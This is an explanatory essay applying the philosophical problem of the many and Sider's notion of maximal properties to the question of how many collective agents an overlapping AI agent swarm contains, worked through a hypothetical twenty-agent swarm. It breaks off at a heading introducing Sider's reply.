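# Counting overlapping AI collectives: maximality and the problem of the many

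## What are AI swarms, group agents and universalism?

An AI swarm is a number of AI agents that exchange messages and work on a shared task, often with one of them in charge. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a human organisation, such as a company or a trade union, is itself an agent with its own goals and beliefs, and the same question arises for AI swarms. A swarm of twenty agents also contains many smaller groups that lack only one or two of its members and behave almost exactly as it does. If the whole swarm is an agent, it is not obvious why these smaller groups are not agents too, so it is unclear how many agents there are. Discussing this question requires knowing how a swarm works, what makes a group an agent, and when several things make up a further thing.

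Counting AI agents and groups has practical uses. According to *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), one worry in AI safety is that several simple systems might accidentally form a "super-agent" with capabilities and goals that none of them has alone, and researchers have begun to look for tests to identify such groups. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that penalties cannot deter an AI agent unless courts can tell which agent caused the harm.

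### Swarms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* defines an agent, very broadly, as a being with the capacity to act. In AI, the word usually means a language model that works through a task step by step with access to tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code. The model is a very large file of numbers that, given some text, produces more text. A running instance is one copy of the model at work, with its own instructions and its own record of what it has read and done. Thousands of instances of one model can run at once, and they share none of their records unless someone has built a channel between them.

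AI agents that can copy themselves are hard to count. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine a home assistant in 2030 that makes seventeen copies of itself to get its owner a faster internet connection. One could count a single agent, because all the copies started out identical, or eighteen, because the original and each copy have their own task and memory. Counting chips doesn't settle the question, because a single conversation with a language model can move between many chips in different parts of the world.

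Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, a benchmark of how well language models run swarms, use a stricter definition than the one above. For them a swarm is a hierarchy. One agent, the orchestrator, plans the work, creates the other agents, hands out the pieces and combines the results. The agents that it creates are its subagents. They come into existence only while the task is under way, they may differ in role, model and tools, and they work in parallel and report back. Each time the orchestrator creates a subagent it fixes a configuration

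φ = (r, m, τ, c),

where r is a description of the subagent's role, m the model it runs on, τ the set of tools it may use, and c the text it starts from. Two subagents with the same four entries therefore start out exactly alike. Gao and colleagues also write H for the set of agents running at a given moment and measure parallelism by the size of H. They count a process as swarm behaviour when that size exceeds one at some stage and the task benefits from being split up.

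Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, sells a swarm of this kind as part of its Kimi assistant. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a review of such systems, treats it as the most openly documented industrial case of a trained orchestrator among those it covers. According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, the first version, from January 2026, was limited to 100 subagents. In the current version, which runs on the company's Kimi K3 model, a single orchestrator directs up to 300 subagents, and a task can take more than 4,000 tool calls. In one demonstration, a user asked for the top three creators in each of a hundred YouTube niches, and the orchestrator created 300 subagents to search at the same time. The limit of 300 comes from Moonshot's own product material, so the review gives it slightly less than its highest confidence rating.

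Swarms differ in how their members share information. In Kimi's swarm, each subagent keeps its own "notebook" of details and passes only its main conclusions to the orchestrator. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*, compares the swarm to a firm with bosses and employees, and lists direct communication between subagents as a planned feature. Other designs give the whole swarm a common memory. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes a research system with a shared message board and a shared task list. Its subagents have no fixed roles, which makes them more interchangeable than human employees usually are. For each new assignment, the surrounding software swaps a subagent's profile, instructions, tools and access to the board, so the same long-lived process can be a "browsing agent" for one task and a "reviewer" for the next.

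### Group agents

A collective agent is a group that itself has goals and beliefs, or is well described as having them, and acts on them. The best-known account of what this requires comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their 2011 book on group agency. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets out their three conditions, which they take to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

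- the agent has representational states, that is, beliefs or something like them about how the world is;
- it has motivational states, such as desires or preferences, about how the world should be;
- it can process these states and act on the basis of them.

On this functional account, something is a belief because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of, so a group can qualify as an agent. For example, a chain of grocery shops has records of what is on its shelves, a target set by its board for how full they should be, and a purchasing procedure that orders stock to close the gap. The records serve as beliefs, the target serves as a goal, and the orders are actions, although perhaps no single employee knows the whole of the stock or cares much about the target.

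Many groups fail the test. Talk of what "the market" demands summarises the behaviour of many buyers and sellers, but the market itself does not set goals or act on them. Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, also excludes reading groups, circles of friends and couples. Their members share intentions, such as going to dinner together, but what the group does depends wholly on its members' attitudes. In a corporation, a political party or a university, by contrast, the group sets the agenda and the members act within it. Lewis-Martin's example is Apple, which carried on without fundamental change after Steve Jobs died, because he had filled a function in a structure that did not depend on him. List and Pettit similarly require that a group agent be able to survive changes in its membership.

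Lewis-Martin thinks that an agent must also be an individual, distinct from its environment and from other systems, and that philosophers have neglected this condition. The three conditions from 2011 specify what an agent must be able to do, but not where one agent stops and another begins. This seldom matters for people, whose bodies mark the boundaries well enough, but it matters a good deal when many groups with almost the same members can all do what an agent does.

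List and Pettit had human institutions in mind, so their account needs some adapting to cover software. Their 2011 conditions are less demanding than the account in Pettit (2023) and carry over more easily. The later account distinguishes five elements of group agency, including the acquiescence of individual members and the authorising of a voice, and it is unclear what either would amount to for a subagent. According to *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on assessing awareness in artificial systems, some philosophers have proposed treating AI systems as group agents on the model of corporations.

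The three conditions would apply to a swarm with a shared message board as follows. The findings on the board and the list of finished tasks represent how things stand. The swarm's goal comes from the user's request and the subtasks the orchestrator draws from it. The swarm acts when its members search, write code and deliver a report, and it adjusts when a finding on the board leads the orchestrator to assign new work. By contrast, if twenty people each open a chat with the same model at noon, the twenty instances are a mere aggregate. Even if they run in the same building, they have no common record or task, and what one finds does not affect what the others do.

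A sceptic could reply that the swarm with the message board is not a collective agent either, because the orchestrator is the only agent of interest and the subagents are its instruments, much as a search engine is an instrument of the person who uses it. This may be the better description of some swarms, particularly those in which only the orchestrator holds the plan and the record. It becomes less plausible the more the work depends on what the subagents jointly know and decide.

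### Parts, sums and universalism

When several things make up a further thing is a question in mereology, the study of part and whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Mereology* (2003, revised 2026) traces the subject back to the Presocratics. Logicians use "part" in a broad sense, in which everything is a part of itself. A proper part of a thing is any part other than the thing itself, as a wheel is of a bicycle. Two things overlap when they have a part in common. Forrest (1998), in *Mereology*, points out that parthood is transitive, unlike membership in a set. If a notebook file is part of a worker and the worker is part of a swarm, then the file is part of the swarm.

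A sum is the object that consists of certain things and nothing else. More exactly, y is a sum of the xs when each of the xs is a part of y and every part of y overlaps at least one of the xs. A bicycle is not the sum of its two wheels because it fails the second condition: its saddle overlaps neither wheel.

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen asked under what conditions several things compose one whole, a problem known as the special composition question. Universalism answers that they always do, so any things, however scattered or ill-assorted, compose an object called their sum. If we treat three blocks on a table as having no smaller parts, the universalist counts seven objects: the three blocks, the three pairs, and all three together. One of the blocks and the Moon also have a sum. Many people find this hard to believe, and Forrest records a long-running dispute over whether scattered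 things have sums, but universalism is a serious position with many defenders. Part of its appeal is that we don't have to say how close together or how well connected things must be to compose something further.

Universalism settles which objects exist but leaves open what they are like, including whether they are agents. The block-and-Moon object has no beliefs or desires, and neither does the sum of the twenty unconnected chat sessions. *Just aware enough* connects the special composition question to systems of many AI agents. It warns that tests on single drones reveal little about what a swarm of drones can do, and that treating every collection of AI components as one agent may hide important differences between them. A universalist can accept both points by holding that all the collections exist but only some of them are agents.

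Social groups can also be objects without being agents. Hawley argues in *Social Mereology* that committees, bands and book groups are concrete things with their members as literal parts. A book group would then be an object, but on Lewis-Martin's view it would still not be an agent. Some philosophers deny that groups are sums of their members. They include a minority, described by Pagano (2023), who hold that a group is just its members, and so is many things rather than one.

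### The twenty-agent example

The running example is an imaginary swarm of one orchestrator and nineteen workers. The workers are subagents with the same model, tools and instructions, and any of them can take over any other's task, much as in *ArcticSwarm*. All twenty members read and write to one message board. By stipulation, the group functions as a collective agent whenever the orchestrator and at least fifteen workers are present.

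The stipulation gives the orchestrator a special place, and experiments with real swarms give some support for that. In the *SwarmBench* experiments, every orchestrator used the same framework and the same pool of subagent models, so the main difference was the orchestrator's own model. Average accuracy across eight kinds of task ranged from about 25 per cent with the weakest orchestrator to about 50 per cent with the strongest. The designers barred the orchestrator from using tools or answering on its own, so it could not complete tasks without subagents. The results therefore do not show that an orchestrator always needs help, nor do they show that swarms in general would collapse without one.

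The threshold of fifteen is arbitrary. A real swarm would more likely get slower and less reliable as workers dropped out, with no sharp point at which it stopped being an agent, but a fixed threshold keeps the arithmetic simple. The example also treats each of the twenty as a single thing with clear boundaries and no overlap with the others. This is a simplification too, since instances move between chips and may share hardware.

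Suppose an engineer shuts down four of the workers. The orchestrator reassigns their tasks, and the remaining sixteen agents carry on with the same goal and message board. By the stipulation, they are a collective agent. If the engineer shuts down a fifth worker, the group no longer functions as a collective agent.

Now suppose that the same sixteen agents are running alongside the other four, and nobody shuts any of them down. If universalism is true, the sixteen have a sum, which is an object in its own right and a proper part of the swarm, and the swarm contains thousands of other such sums. The stipulation makes the sixteen a collective agent once the other four have stopped, but it does not settle whether they are one while the four are still running.

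## Why does one swarm seem to contain thousands of agents?

Philosophers have discussed a similar puzzle since 1980, when Peter Unger and Peter Geach each published an argument that where we see one ordinary thing, such as a cloud or a cat, there are really a great many, which share almost all their parts. Unger named it the problem of the many. Neither author applied it to software, so the discussion of swarms below extends their arguments beyond what they claimed.

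### The cloud and the cat

A cloud is a mass of water droplets that thins out gradually, with no clear edge, even if it looks sharp-edged from the ground. In *The Mental Problems of the Many*, a later restatement of his argument, Unger picks out two droplets on opposite sides of a cloud and considers two collections of droplets that differ only in which one of the pair they include. The collections contain equally many droplets, may have the same mass and volume, and have an equal claim to be the cloud. So if either is a cloud, both are.

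Many other droplets near the edge could be swapped in equally well, so the number of candidates grows quickly. In *Too Many Cats*, Jones (2010) assumes millions of droplets on the boundary and millions more just outside it. Swapping any boundary droplet for any outside one gives a new candidate, so there are at least a million million clouds instead of the one we expected.

*A Hylomorphic Solution to the Problem of the Many* (Squires, 2024) points out that Unger often stated his original argument as a conditional: if there is one cloud, there are countless overlapping ones. In 1980 Unger concluded that there are no clouds. He has since changed his mind and can now tolerate the idea that he has billions of overlapping bodies, but he still finds it incredible that billions of thinkers are sitting in his chair.

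Geach's version concerns a cat called Tibbles, who is alone on a mat and has at least 1,000 hairs. The blog post *Geach on the Cat on the Mat Problem* (2006) reproduces the passage, which Geach developed from a puzzle by the medieval logician William of Sherwood. If someone plucked out one hair, the rest of the feline tissue on the mat would clearly be a cat. But plucking a hair does not create a cat, so the rest must have been a cat already. The same is true for each of the other hairs, and the whole mass of tissue is also a cat, so there are at least 1,001 cats on the mat.

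Geach's reasoning applies almost unchanged to the sixteen agents. They are a collective agent once the other four workers have stopped, and shutting down four workers does not seem to create an agent. So the sixteen must already have been a collective agent before the shutdown.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* traces this kind of reasoning to two assumptions. The first is that the candidate would be a cloud if the droplets outside it did not exist. The second is that being a cloud is an intrinsic property, meaning that whether something is a cloud does not depend on whether other things exist. The entry sees little reason to believe the second assumption. If many more droplets gathered around an existing cloud, there would still be one cloud in the sky, and the original mass, although unchanged in itself, would now be only part of it. Similarly, if an engineer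 added four workers to a swarm of sixteen, we would normally say that one collective agent had grown, not that the original sixteen carried on as an agent inside a new one.

David Lewis (1999) objects differently in *Many, but almost one*, first published in 1993. He argues that plucking the hair turns the rest of the tissue from a part of Tibbles into the whole of Tibbles, so the cat on the mat afterwards is the same one that was there before. This reply assumes that things have temporal parts, or stages, which lets the tissue and the cat share their later stages without having shared their earlier ones. Geach rejected that assumption. If we accept it, the engineer's shutdown turns the sixteen from most of a collective agent into the whole of one.

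### Borderline members and missing members

Lewis thinks Geach's puzzle becomes a real paradox when Tibbles the cat is shedding. Hairs work loose gradually, and for a while a loose hair is neither definitely part of the cat nor definitely not. Tibbles with the loose hair and Tibbles without it are then equally good candidates for being the cat. Unger thinks his puzzle would arise even if the cat's boundary were sharp. Jones calls Unger's the puzzle of too many candidates and Lewis's the puzzle of borderline candidates. He argues that we cannot tell whether the two puzzles are the same until we have an account of vagueness.

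A swarm can have borderline members too. Suppose there are three besides the twenty clear ones. One is another firm's search agent, which the orchestrator sometimes consults. One is a reviewer that the user started separately but that reads the message board, and one is left over from an earlier task and still posts occasionally. Each could count as in or out, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 candidate swarms, with between twenty and twenty-three members.

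The problem also arises when there is nothing borderline about the part we leave out. Squires imagines a body made of continuous stuff, with no droplets or particles. If 1 per cent of it vanished, the other 99 per cent would presumably still be a cloud, and so, by the reasoning above, it is a cloud now. In the swarm of twenty, all nineteen workers are definitely members. We can still ask about any group that contains the orchestrator and at least fifteen of them. The number of ways to choose k workers from nineteen is written C(19,k), so the number of these groups is

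C(19,15) + C(19,16) + C(19,17) + C(19,18) + C(19,19) = 3,876 + 969 + 171 + 19 + 1 = 5,036.

One of the 5,036 groups is the whole swarm of 19 workers. Another 19 groups each lack one worker, and more than three-quarters of the total lack four. Each worker belongs to 4,048 of the groups and is missing from the other 988.

These two forms of the problem need different treatment. A strict rule about who counts as a member of the swarm would reduce the eight rival wholes to one. It would not eliminate the 5,036 groups, because they do not arise from doubt about membership.

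### The argument for swarms, premise by premise

The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out the cloud puzzle as eight claims that each seem true but cannot all be true together. A shorter version for swarms has four premises:

1. Existence: each of the 5,036 groups has a sum.
2. Performance: each of these sums does what the whole swarm does.
3. Sufficiency: whatever does what an agent does is an agent.
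4. Distinctness: no two of the sums are the same object, because any two of them differ in at least one member.

It seems to follow that if the swarm is a collective agent, then 5,036 collective agents are present.

Existence follows from universalism, but the argument does not need it. Jones shows that we can restate Unger's puzzle without mentioning sums. Instead of saying that some droplets make up an object that is a cloud, we say that the droplets are collectively a cloud. Many slightly different collections of droplets then have an equal claim to be a cloud. So philosophers who think that a group is just its members still have to say which members are together an agent.

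*Spacetimes with Semantics (II), Scaling of agency, semantics, and tenancy* (2015), a formal theory of how agents combine into larger ones, similarly allows an observer, in principle, to draw a line around any collection of agents and call it a super-agent. The theory separates the promises that members make to each other from those they make to agents outside the line. If we draw the line around sixteen members of the swarm, their promises to the other four become promises to outsiders, although the messages themselves are the same.

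The sufficiency premise fits the functional account of group agency. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) reports a more demanding criterion from Christian List, on which a collective counts as an agent when our social-scientific theories represent it as goal-directed and could not otherwise make sense of its behaviour. The subgroups may well fail this test, because the goal of the twenty is enough to explain why the sixteen are searching for price lists. But the sixteen would pass if the other four stopped, so whether they pass depends on what is running alongside them.

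Unger also argued from similarity that anything differing only minutely from a typical cloud is itself a cloud. The philosopher Hud Hudson noticed an apparent counterexample. A cloud together with one droplet from a distant bathtub is not a cloud, although it differs from one by a single droplet. Jones replies that the similarity has to be in the respects that matter for being a cloud, and that a large gap in space matters a lot. In the swarm, leaving out the orchestrator or a worker changes one member in twenty either way, but by stipulation only leaving out the orchestrator stops the group from functioning as an agent.

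Another argument is that anyone who thinks only one candidate counts needs to say what picks it out. Unger calls this a selection principle, and there doesn't seem to be one for clouds. For a swarm, the obvious principle is the software's list of the agents it started for the task, but that list doesn't seem to have much to do with beliefs and goals. If an engineer deleted a worker's name from the list but left the worker running, the swarm would go on exactly as before, and it would be odd to say that a different group had become the agent.

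### The standard replies

Philosophers have proposed many solutions. Most deny one of the premises or the step from distinct agents to a large count. The table shows how each solution would apply to the swarm.

| Reply | What it denies | Result for the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| There are no composite things | Existence | There are agents at most one by one, and no sums of them |
| It is a brute fact which things make up a whole | Existence, for all groups but one | One group is the agent, and nothing explains why |
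| There really are that many | Nothing | There are 5,036 collective agents |
| We do not count by strict identity | The step from distinct agents to a count of 5,036 | The groups differ but count as one agent |
| The words are vague | Sufficiency | Exactly one group is the agent, but it is unsettled which |
| Agency is maximal | Sufficiency | The whole is the agent, and its large parts are not |

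Given Jones's restatement, denying that composites exist is not enough to escape the argument. The twenty agents could still collectively be an agent, and so could any nineteen of them that include the orchestrator. One also has to deny that any group of AI agents is ever collectively an agent. This is much easier to believe than the parallel claim that there are no cats, because it still allows for the twenty individual agents and doesn't require explaining away an animal we can see.

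Ned Markosian gives the brute-fact reply that there is no general explanation of when things compose something. Terence Horgan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, complains that this leaves many specific facts that follow no principle. Jones considers a variant that would deny sufficiency instead, on which all the sums exist but only one belongs to the relevant kind. He objects that both views show how there could be just one cloud but give no reason to think there is. A brute fact could favour the group without worker 7 just as well as the whole swarm.

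Geach rejected counting by strict identity. On his view, the 1,001 masses of tissue are different masses but the same cat, so there is one cat on the mat. Many philosophers object that the same cat ought to have the same parts, and one of these masses includes a hair that another lacks. Lewis kept strict identity but thought we often count more loosely, and he also offered a solution based on vagueness.

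### Does a subgroup act, or only the whole?

Of the premises, performance depends most on how swarms work. Suppose worker 7 discovers that a price list is out of date and posts this on the message board. The orchestrator changes the plan, and the swarm delivers a report with the right prices. It is then unclear whether the other nineteen agents delivered that report.

One answer is that the other nineteen workers did the job, with worker 7 as their adviser. A person who acts on a friend's tip still acts, and the nineteen read worker 7's tip, formed a view and adjusted their plan. On this account, all 5,036 groups did the job, each with different advisers.

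The other answer is that the nineteen agents did only most of the work. If eleven footballers win a match, it is wrong to say that ten of them won it, even if ten could have. On this account, a group has done something only if it includes everyone who contributed. If every agent contributed to the report, only the whole swarm delivered it. But if two workers were idle, four groups include every contributor: the eighteen agents that did the work, the two groups that add one idle worker, and the whole swarm.

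The strict answer therefore sharply reduces the number of candidates, but it does not reliably leave only one. It also makes the agent change from task to task, depending on who was busy. We don't usually say that a company shrinks when one of its accountants is on holiday. The ability to act seems a better guide to being an agent than contributing to a particular action, and the stipulation gives all 5,036 groups this ability when the others are absent.

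Researchers often test what a group can do without one of its members. *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (2025) describes the usual method for debates between language models, which is to exclude one agent and see how the result changes. Because this is difficult with large language models, the paper proposes an approximation that takes fewer queries. Both versions of the test correspond to plucking the hair in Geach's argument. They can show that the other members would manage alone, but it takes a separate argument to show that those members are an agent of their own while the excluded member is still working.

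The results of such tests vary widely. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines methods that make these systems more efficient by removing agents or the links between them, and warns that if random removal preserves performance, many of the agents may not have been essential to the answer. Such a system would support the performance premise. *PublicAgent* (2025), a system for analysing public data, gives contrary evidence. Its designers removed one specialised agent at a time and concluded that the roles were complementary rather than redundant. When they removed the agent responsible for analysis, the full system was the more factually accurate in 42 per cent of queries with one underlying model and 96 per cent with another, so the agent was nearly dispensable with the first model and close to essential with the second.

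One system can also contain both dispensable and indispensable members. *AgenticPruner* (2026) describes a group of agents that shrinks image-recognition networks without losing too much accuracy. The full group produced a network with 77.04 per cent accuracy. Removing the agent that measures the network's computing requirements lowered this to 76.15 per cent. Removing the coordinating "master" agent lowered it to 75.82 per cent, and the group then needed about 50 per cent more revisions. Removing the agent that retrains the network after the cuts lowered it to 39.69 per cent. The indispensable member here was a specialist rather than the coordinator, the reverse of the running example.

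If one worker in the example had a job that no other could do, the 988 groups without that worker would drop out, leaving 4,048. With five such workers, only the 1,471 groups that include all five would remain. Specialisation therefore reduces the overcounting but eliminates it only if every worker is essential.

Jones also points out that if many cats almost coincide on the mat, almost anything one of them causes, the others cause too. Likewise, thousands of agents would each have caused the swarm's report. Some philosophers think the world does not contain duplicate causes on this scale, and they could treat this as a reason to reject the performance premise. But the duplication is milder than when two gunmen fire at the same victim, because the groups act through largely the same members doing the same work.

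### How swarms differ from clouds

A cloud contains an enormous number of droplets, so two candidates that differ by one droplet are almost exactly alike. Leaving one worker out of the swarm removes a twentieth of its members, and leaving out four removes a fifth. Unger's argument from similarity concerns minute differences, so it gives little support for counting the groups that lack four workers, which are most of the 5,036. Those groups qualify because of the stipulation that sixteen agents are enough. In a swarm with 300 subagents, like Moonshot AI's largest, one missing subagent would matter much less, and the comparison with clouds would be closer.

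Swarms also have discrete members and keep records. A worker is normally either running or not, whereas a droplet's membership of a cloud fades with distance. A log can show which agents posted on the board, which ones the orchestrator consulted and which did nothing. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* measures activity this way, counting each agent's turn in each round as one call to a language model. With such records we can find out which agents contributed to the report about prices, but we could never find out which droplets produced a shower of rain. We would still have to decide whether a group must include every contributor to have acted.

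Each worker in a swarm is itself an agent, whereas a cat's hairs are not cats and a cloud's droplets are not clouds. A swarm of twenty workers therefore contains twenty agents before we consider any groups. The problem of the many adds all the overlapping groups that are larger than one worker and smaller than the whole swarm. Arbel and colleagues propose counting agents by identifying coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, but two groups that differ by one worker have nearly the same bundle.

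Some groups within a swarm have a much better claim to be agents of their own. Suppose the orchestrator asks five workers to check the legal sources, puts one of them in charge and gives them a separate section of the message board. This subteam has its own goal and findings, and it might reject a source that the rest of the swarm wants to use. We would have to mention the subteam's goal to explain the rejection, so the subteam might pass List's test. It is not one of the 5,036 groups, because it lacks the orchestrator and has too few workers. Counting it as an agent alongside the swarm would be no stranger than counting a company's legal department alongside the company.

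The group of everyone except worker 7 has no task of its own, and people wouldn't normally think of it as a unit. *Spacetimes with Semantics (II)* distinguishes several ways in which agents can form a collective, such as being symmetrical or coordinating their behaviour. If being alike were enough, any few interchangeable workers would count as a collective, but the legal subteam stands out because its members coordinate on a separate task.

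A membership list alone does not always show which kind of group it describes. If the orchestrator drafts the report with fifteen of the workers and leaves the other four to check references, the sixteen drafters are a real subteam as well as one of the 5,036 candidates. They might be an agent because they draft the report together, even if their ability to do the whole job without the other four gave them no claim to be one.

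## What is a maximal property, and is consciousness one?

A standard reply to the overcounting argument is that agency is a maximal property, meaning that large parts of an agent are not themselves agents while the rest of it is present. On this view, the sixteen agents would be a collective agent if they worked alone, but they are not one while the other four are working with them. The idea comes from the philosopher Theodore Sider, who applied it to houses, rocks and consciousness. The philosopher Trenton Merricks disputed Sider's conclusion about consciousness.

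### Houses, rocks and spheres

Sider (2001), in *Maximality and Intrinsic Properties*, considers a house and the object made up of all of it except one window, which he calls house-minus. House-minus has walls, a roof, doors and all the other windows, but we wouldn't call it a house. If we did, we would have to say the same about the house minus any other window, door or brick. Sider would then own thousands of houses, but he says he owns only one. Yet if the builders had never put in the window, house-minus, or something exactly like it, would have been a house with a hole in the wall.

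A property F is maximal if, roughly, large parts of an F are not themselves Fs. For example, a cat minus its tail is not a second cat. Sider adds in a footnote that the large parts must fail to be Fs *because* they are large parts of an F. He leaves open how large a part has to be, which may vary from one property to another. He thinks most everyday nouns express maximal properties.

Maximal properties belong to a wider class that Sider calls border-sensitive. A property is border-sensitive if whether a thing has it depends on what is going on just outside the thing's borders. His example is a solid cube of gold with edges one metre long, which has a spherical part one metre across. Sider thinks that this part is spherical but is not a sphere, and that we would have to cut it out of the cube to get one. Being a sphere is also maximal, because spheres don't generally have other spheres as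 parts. But the part in the cube isn't inside any larger sphere, so it is excluded by the gold around it rather than by maximality. A geometry teacher might say that there is a sphere in the cube, and Sider's only evidence to the contrary is how the word strikes him. The case of the house is more convincing, because hardly anyone would say that a person with one house owns thousands.

Sider suggests that we can split a maximal property into two components. One is what the thing has to be like in itself, and the other is a condition about what it is part of. He marks the first with a star. House-minus has everything that a house needs in itself, so it is a house\*, and likewise a rock-like portion of a larger rock is a rock\*. In general,

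x is F if and only if x is F\* and x is not part of a slightly larger F\*.

Sider states this in full only for rocks, and adds that the smaller rock\* must be a seamless part of the larger one. For other properties he claims only that an F must meet both conditions, because there may be further conditions. For example, perhaps nothing is a chair unless someone made it with the right intentions. A chair-shaped object that formed by chance in outer space would then be a chair\* and part of nothing larger, but it would not be a chair.

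The second condition mentions larger house\*s rather than larger houses. If it mentioned houses, the definition would be circular, because we could not tell whether house-minus is a house without first knowing which of the things around it are houses. The wording also helps with another of Sider's examples, a house with a substantial extension. The original building would be a house if someone demolished the extension, but the condition excludes it even if it is much smaller than the whole. The original building plus a metre of the extension would presumably also make a house on its own, so it is a slightly larger house\* that contains the original building.

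### Intrinsic and extrinsic properties

Maximality matters to philosophers partly because it affects which properties are intrinsic. A thing has its intrinsic properties because of what it is like in itself, and its extrinsic properties partly because of what lies outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) gives mass and weight as examples. An astronaut's weight changes on the Moon because it depends on the gravity around her, but her mass stays the same. *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?* (Mørch 2019) gives the example of being the tallest person in the room, a property someone can lose without changing, because a taller person walks in.

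David Lewis proposed a more exact test, on which a property is intrinsic if two possible duplicates can never differ in it. A vase's shape is intrinsic because two perfect copies of the vase can't differ in shape. Its location isn't, because one copy can be in a museum while the other is in a cupboard. Two things are duplicates if their parts, down to the smallest, have the same basic properties and stand in the same basic relations to each other. By "basic" Lewis means the properties on which everything else depends. Physicalists, who think that everything depends on the physical, will take these to be properties of subatomic particles.

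On this test, being a house is extrinsic. If the window had never existed, house-minus would have been a duplicate of house-minus as it actually is, with every brick and beam matching. But it would then have been a house, and it actually isn't one, so being a house can differ between duplicates.

The duplicate argument depends on the premise that house-minus is not a house. Someone who accepts that the street contains thousands of overlapping houses will say that both duplicates are houses and that being a house is intrinsic. So the argument shows only that anyone who avoids overcounting in Sider's way must accept that whether something is a house depends on its surroundings. It does not by itself rule out overcounting.

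*Maximality, duplication, and intrinsic value* (2011) agrees with Sider that maximality is extrinsic but argues that his argument for this is too simple. It claims that an argument Peter van Inwagen gave for a principle about duplicates can be extended to defeat Sider's. The paper replaces Sider's argument with a more complex one that relies on van Inwagen's own commitments about causation and possibility. It also concludes that moral properties are border-sensitive, so two physically identical things can differ in moral value. That would matter a good deal if large parts of persons had all the intrinsic properties that persons have. Because the paper still concludes that maximality is extrinsic, its objection does not undermine the rest of Sider's account.

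Another test, more appealing but less reliable, counts a property as intrinsic if a thing could have it even if nothing else existed. A lone object can be a cube, but it can't be six metres from a rhododendron. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a lone object can also have the property of being alone, which is obviously not intrinsic. Rae Langton and Lewis therefore proposed a stricter test in 1998, which a property passes only if a lone thing could have it or lack it, and so could an accompanied thing. They also excluded artificial either-or properties that would otherwise pass, such as being either a lone cube or an accompanied thing that is not a cube.

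Sider wrote his 2001 paper largely to show that this stricter test still fails. Being a rock passes all four parts: there could be a universe with only one rock in it, or with only one thing that is not a rock, and our own universe contains both rocks and other things. "Rock" is also not an artificial either-or concept. But a portion in the middle of a boulder is not a rock, however closely it resembles one, so being a rock is extrinsic. Langton and Lewis could reply that being a rock is not a natural enough property for their test to cover. Sider answers that they meant their theory to work on any reasonable view of which properties are natural, and that on one such view these include the properties we think about most in ordinary life. This doesn't refute every version of their theory, but it shows that being able to exist alone with a property is poor evidence that the property is intrinsic.

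### Why ordinary nouns are maximal

We could have had a word that applied to every house\*, including house-minus. In *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, Sider (2003) gives two reasons why we don't have one, and both concern convenience rather than anything about the bricks. First, we want to count things, and a word that applied to thousands of objects on each plot of land would be useless for counting houses. Second, we want to refer to particular things. The noun in "the cat" or "that rock" helps to pick out what we mean, and it could not do this if it applied equally to thousands of objects in the same place.

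This plausibly explains why the words are useful, but we could get the same benefits in another way. If house-minus were a house but people ignored differences of one window when they counted, Sider would still own one house for all practical purposes. Sider replies that we should set counting aside and ask directly whether house-minus is a house, and to him it clearly seems not to be. He contrasts this with cases where it is unclear whether some small object is part of the house, so several candidates have slightly different boundaries. None of those candidates seems more like a house than the others, whereas house-minus definitely lacks something the house has. He also argues that Lewis's solution based on vagueness presupposes maximality.

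If Sider is right about the reasons, then whether house-minus is a house depends partly on what suits the people who use the word. He accepts this and does not think it makes the starred properties any less real. That seems harmless for houses. Someone who knows where all the bricks are, and which groups of them would make a house on their own, knows everything about how many houses there are except how people use the word. It is less obvious that the same is true of the number of conscious beings in a room.

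### Mary, Martha and Martha-minus

Merricks (1998), in *Against the Doctrine of Microphysical Supervenience*, uses an example like house-minus to argue against microphysical supervenience, the popular view that the intrinsic properties of a whole depend entirely on its atoms. On this view, if some atoms compose an object with certain intrinsic properties, then any other atoms that match them and have the same causal and spatial relations to each other must compose an object with the same intrinsic properties. The principle therefore covers both whether the atoms compose an object and what that object is like.

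The example concerns a woman who accidentally cuts off her left index finger. Sider retells it with two women, and his version has become common. Mary has lost her right index finger. Martha is exactly like Mary except that she still has hers. Martha-minus is the object made up of all of Martha except that finger. The argument depends on four claims:

1. Mary is conscious.
2. Martha-minus is not conscious.
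3. Mary and Martha-minus match atom for atom.
4. Being conscious is an intrinsic property.

If all four claims are true, then two objects that match atom for atom differ in an intrinsic property, and microphysical supervenience is false. Mary's consciousness and the atom-for-atom match are stipulated, so the dispute is about the other two claims.

Merricks denies that Martha-minus is conscious because he thinks there is only one conscious being in Martha's chair. If Martha-minus were conscious, then so would all of Martha except a tooth, all of her except a toe, and a great many of her other large parts. Merricks finds it incredible that a "mighty host" of thinkers is sitting in his chair and wearing his shirt. Denying that Martha-minus exists would not save the principle. The atoms in Mary that match Martha-minus's do compose something, so the principle would be wrong about when atoms compose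 an object.

Mary's wound bleeds and heals, so one might object that the atoms in the two women would not match. To avoid this, Merricks replaces the finger with a single atom in a finger, which ceases to exist in an instant. At the first moment afterwards, none of the other atoms has had time to react. This version is less medically plausible, but it only has to be possible, and it makes the contrast between the two objects as small as it can be.

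The remaining claim is that consciousness is intrinsic. Merricks appeals to something like the loneliness test. Most theists believe that God might have created nothing, in which case a single conscious being would have existed alone. Solipsism, the view that nothing exists except one's own mind, is a non-theological example. It is surely false, but it is coherent. By contrast, nothing could be three feet from a dog in a universe with no dogs. Merricks calls passing this test a "mark" of the intrinsic rather than a definition, and he excludes cases such as being the only object in the universe and properties that depend on the past or future.

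### Sider's reply

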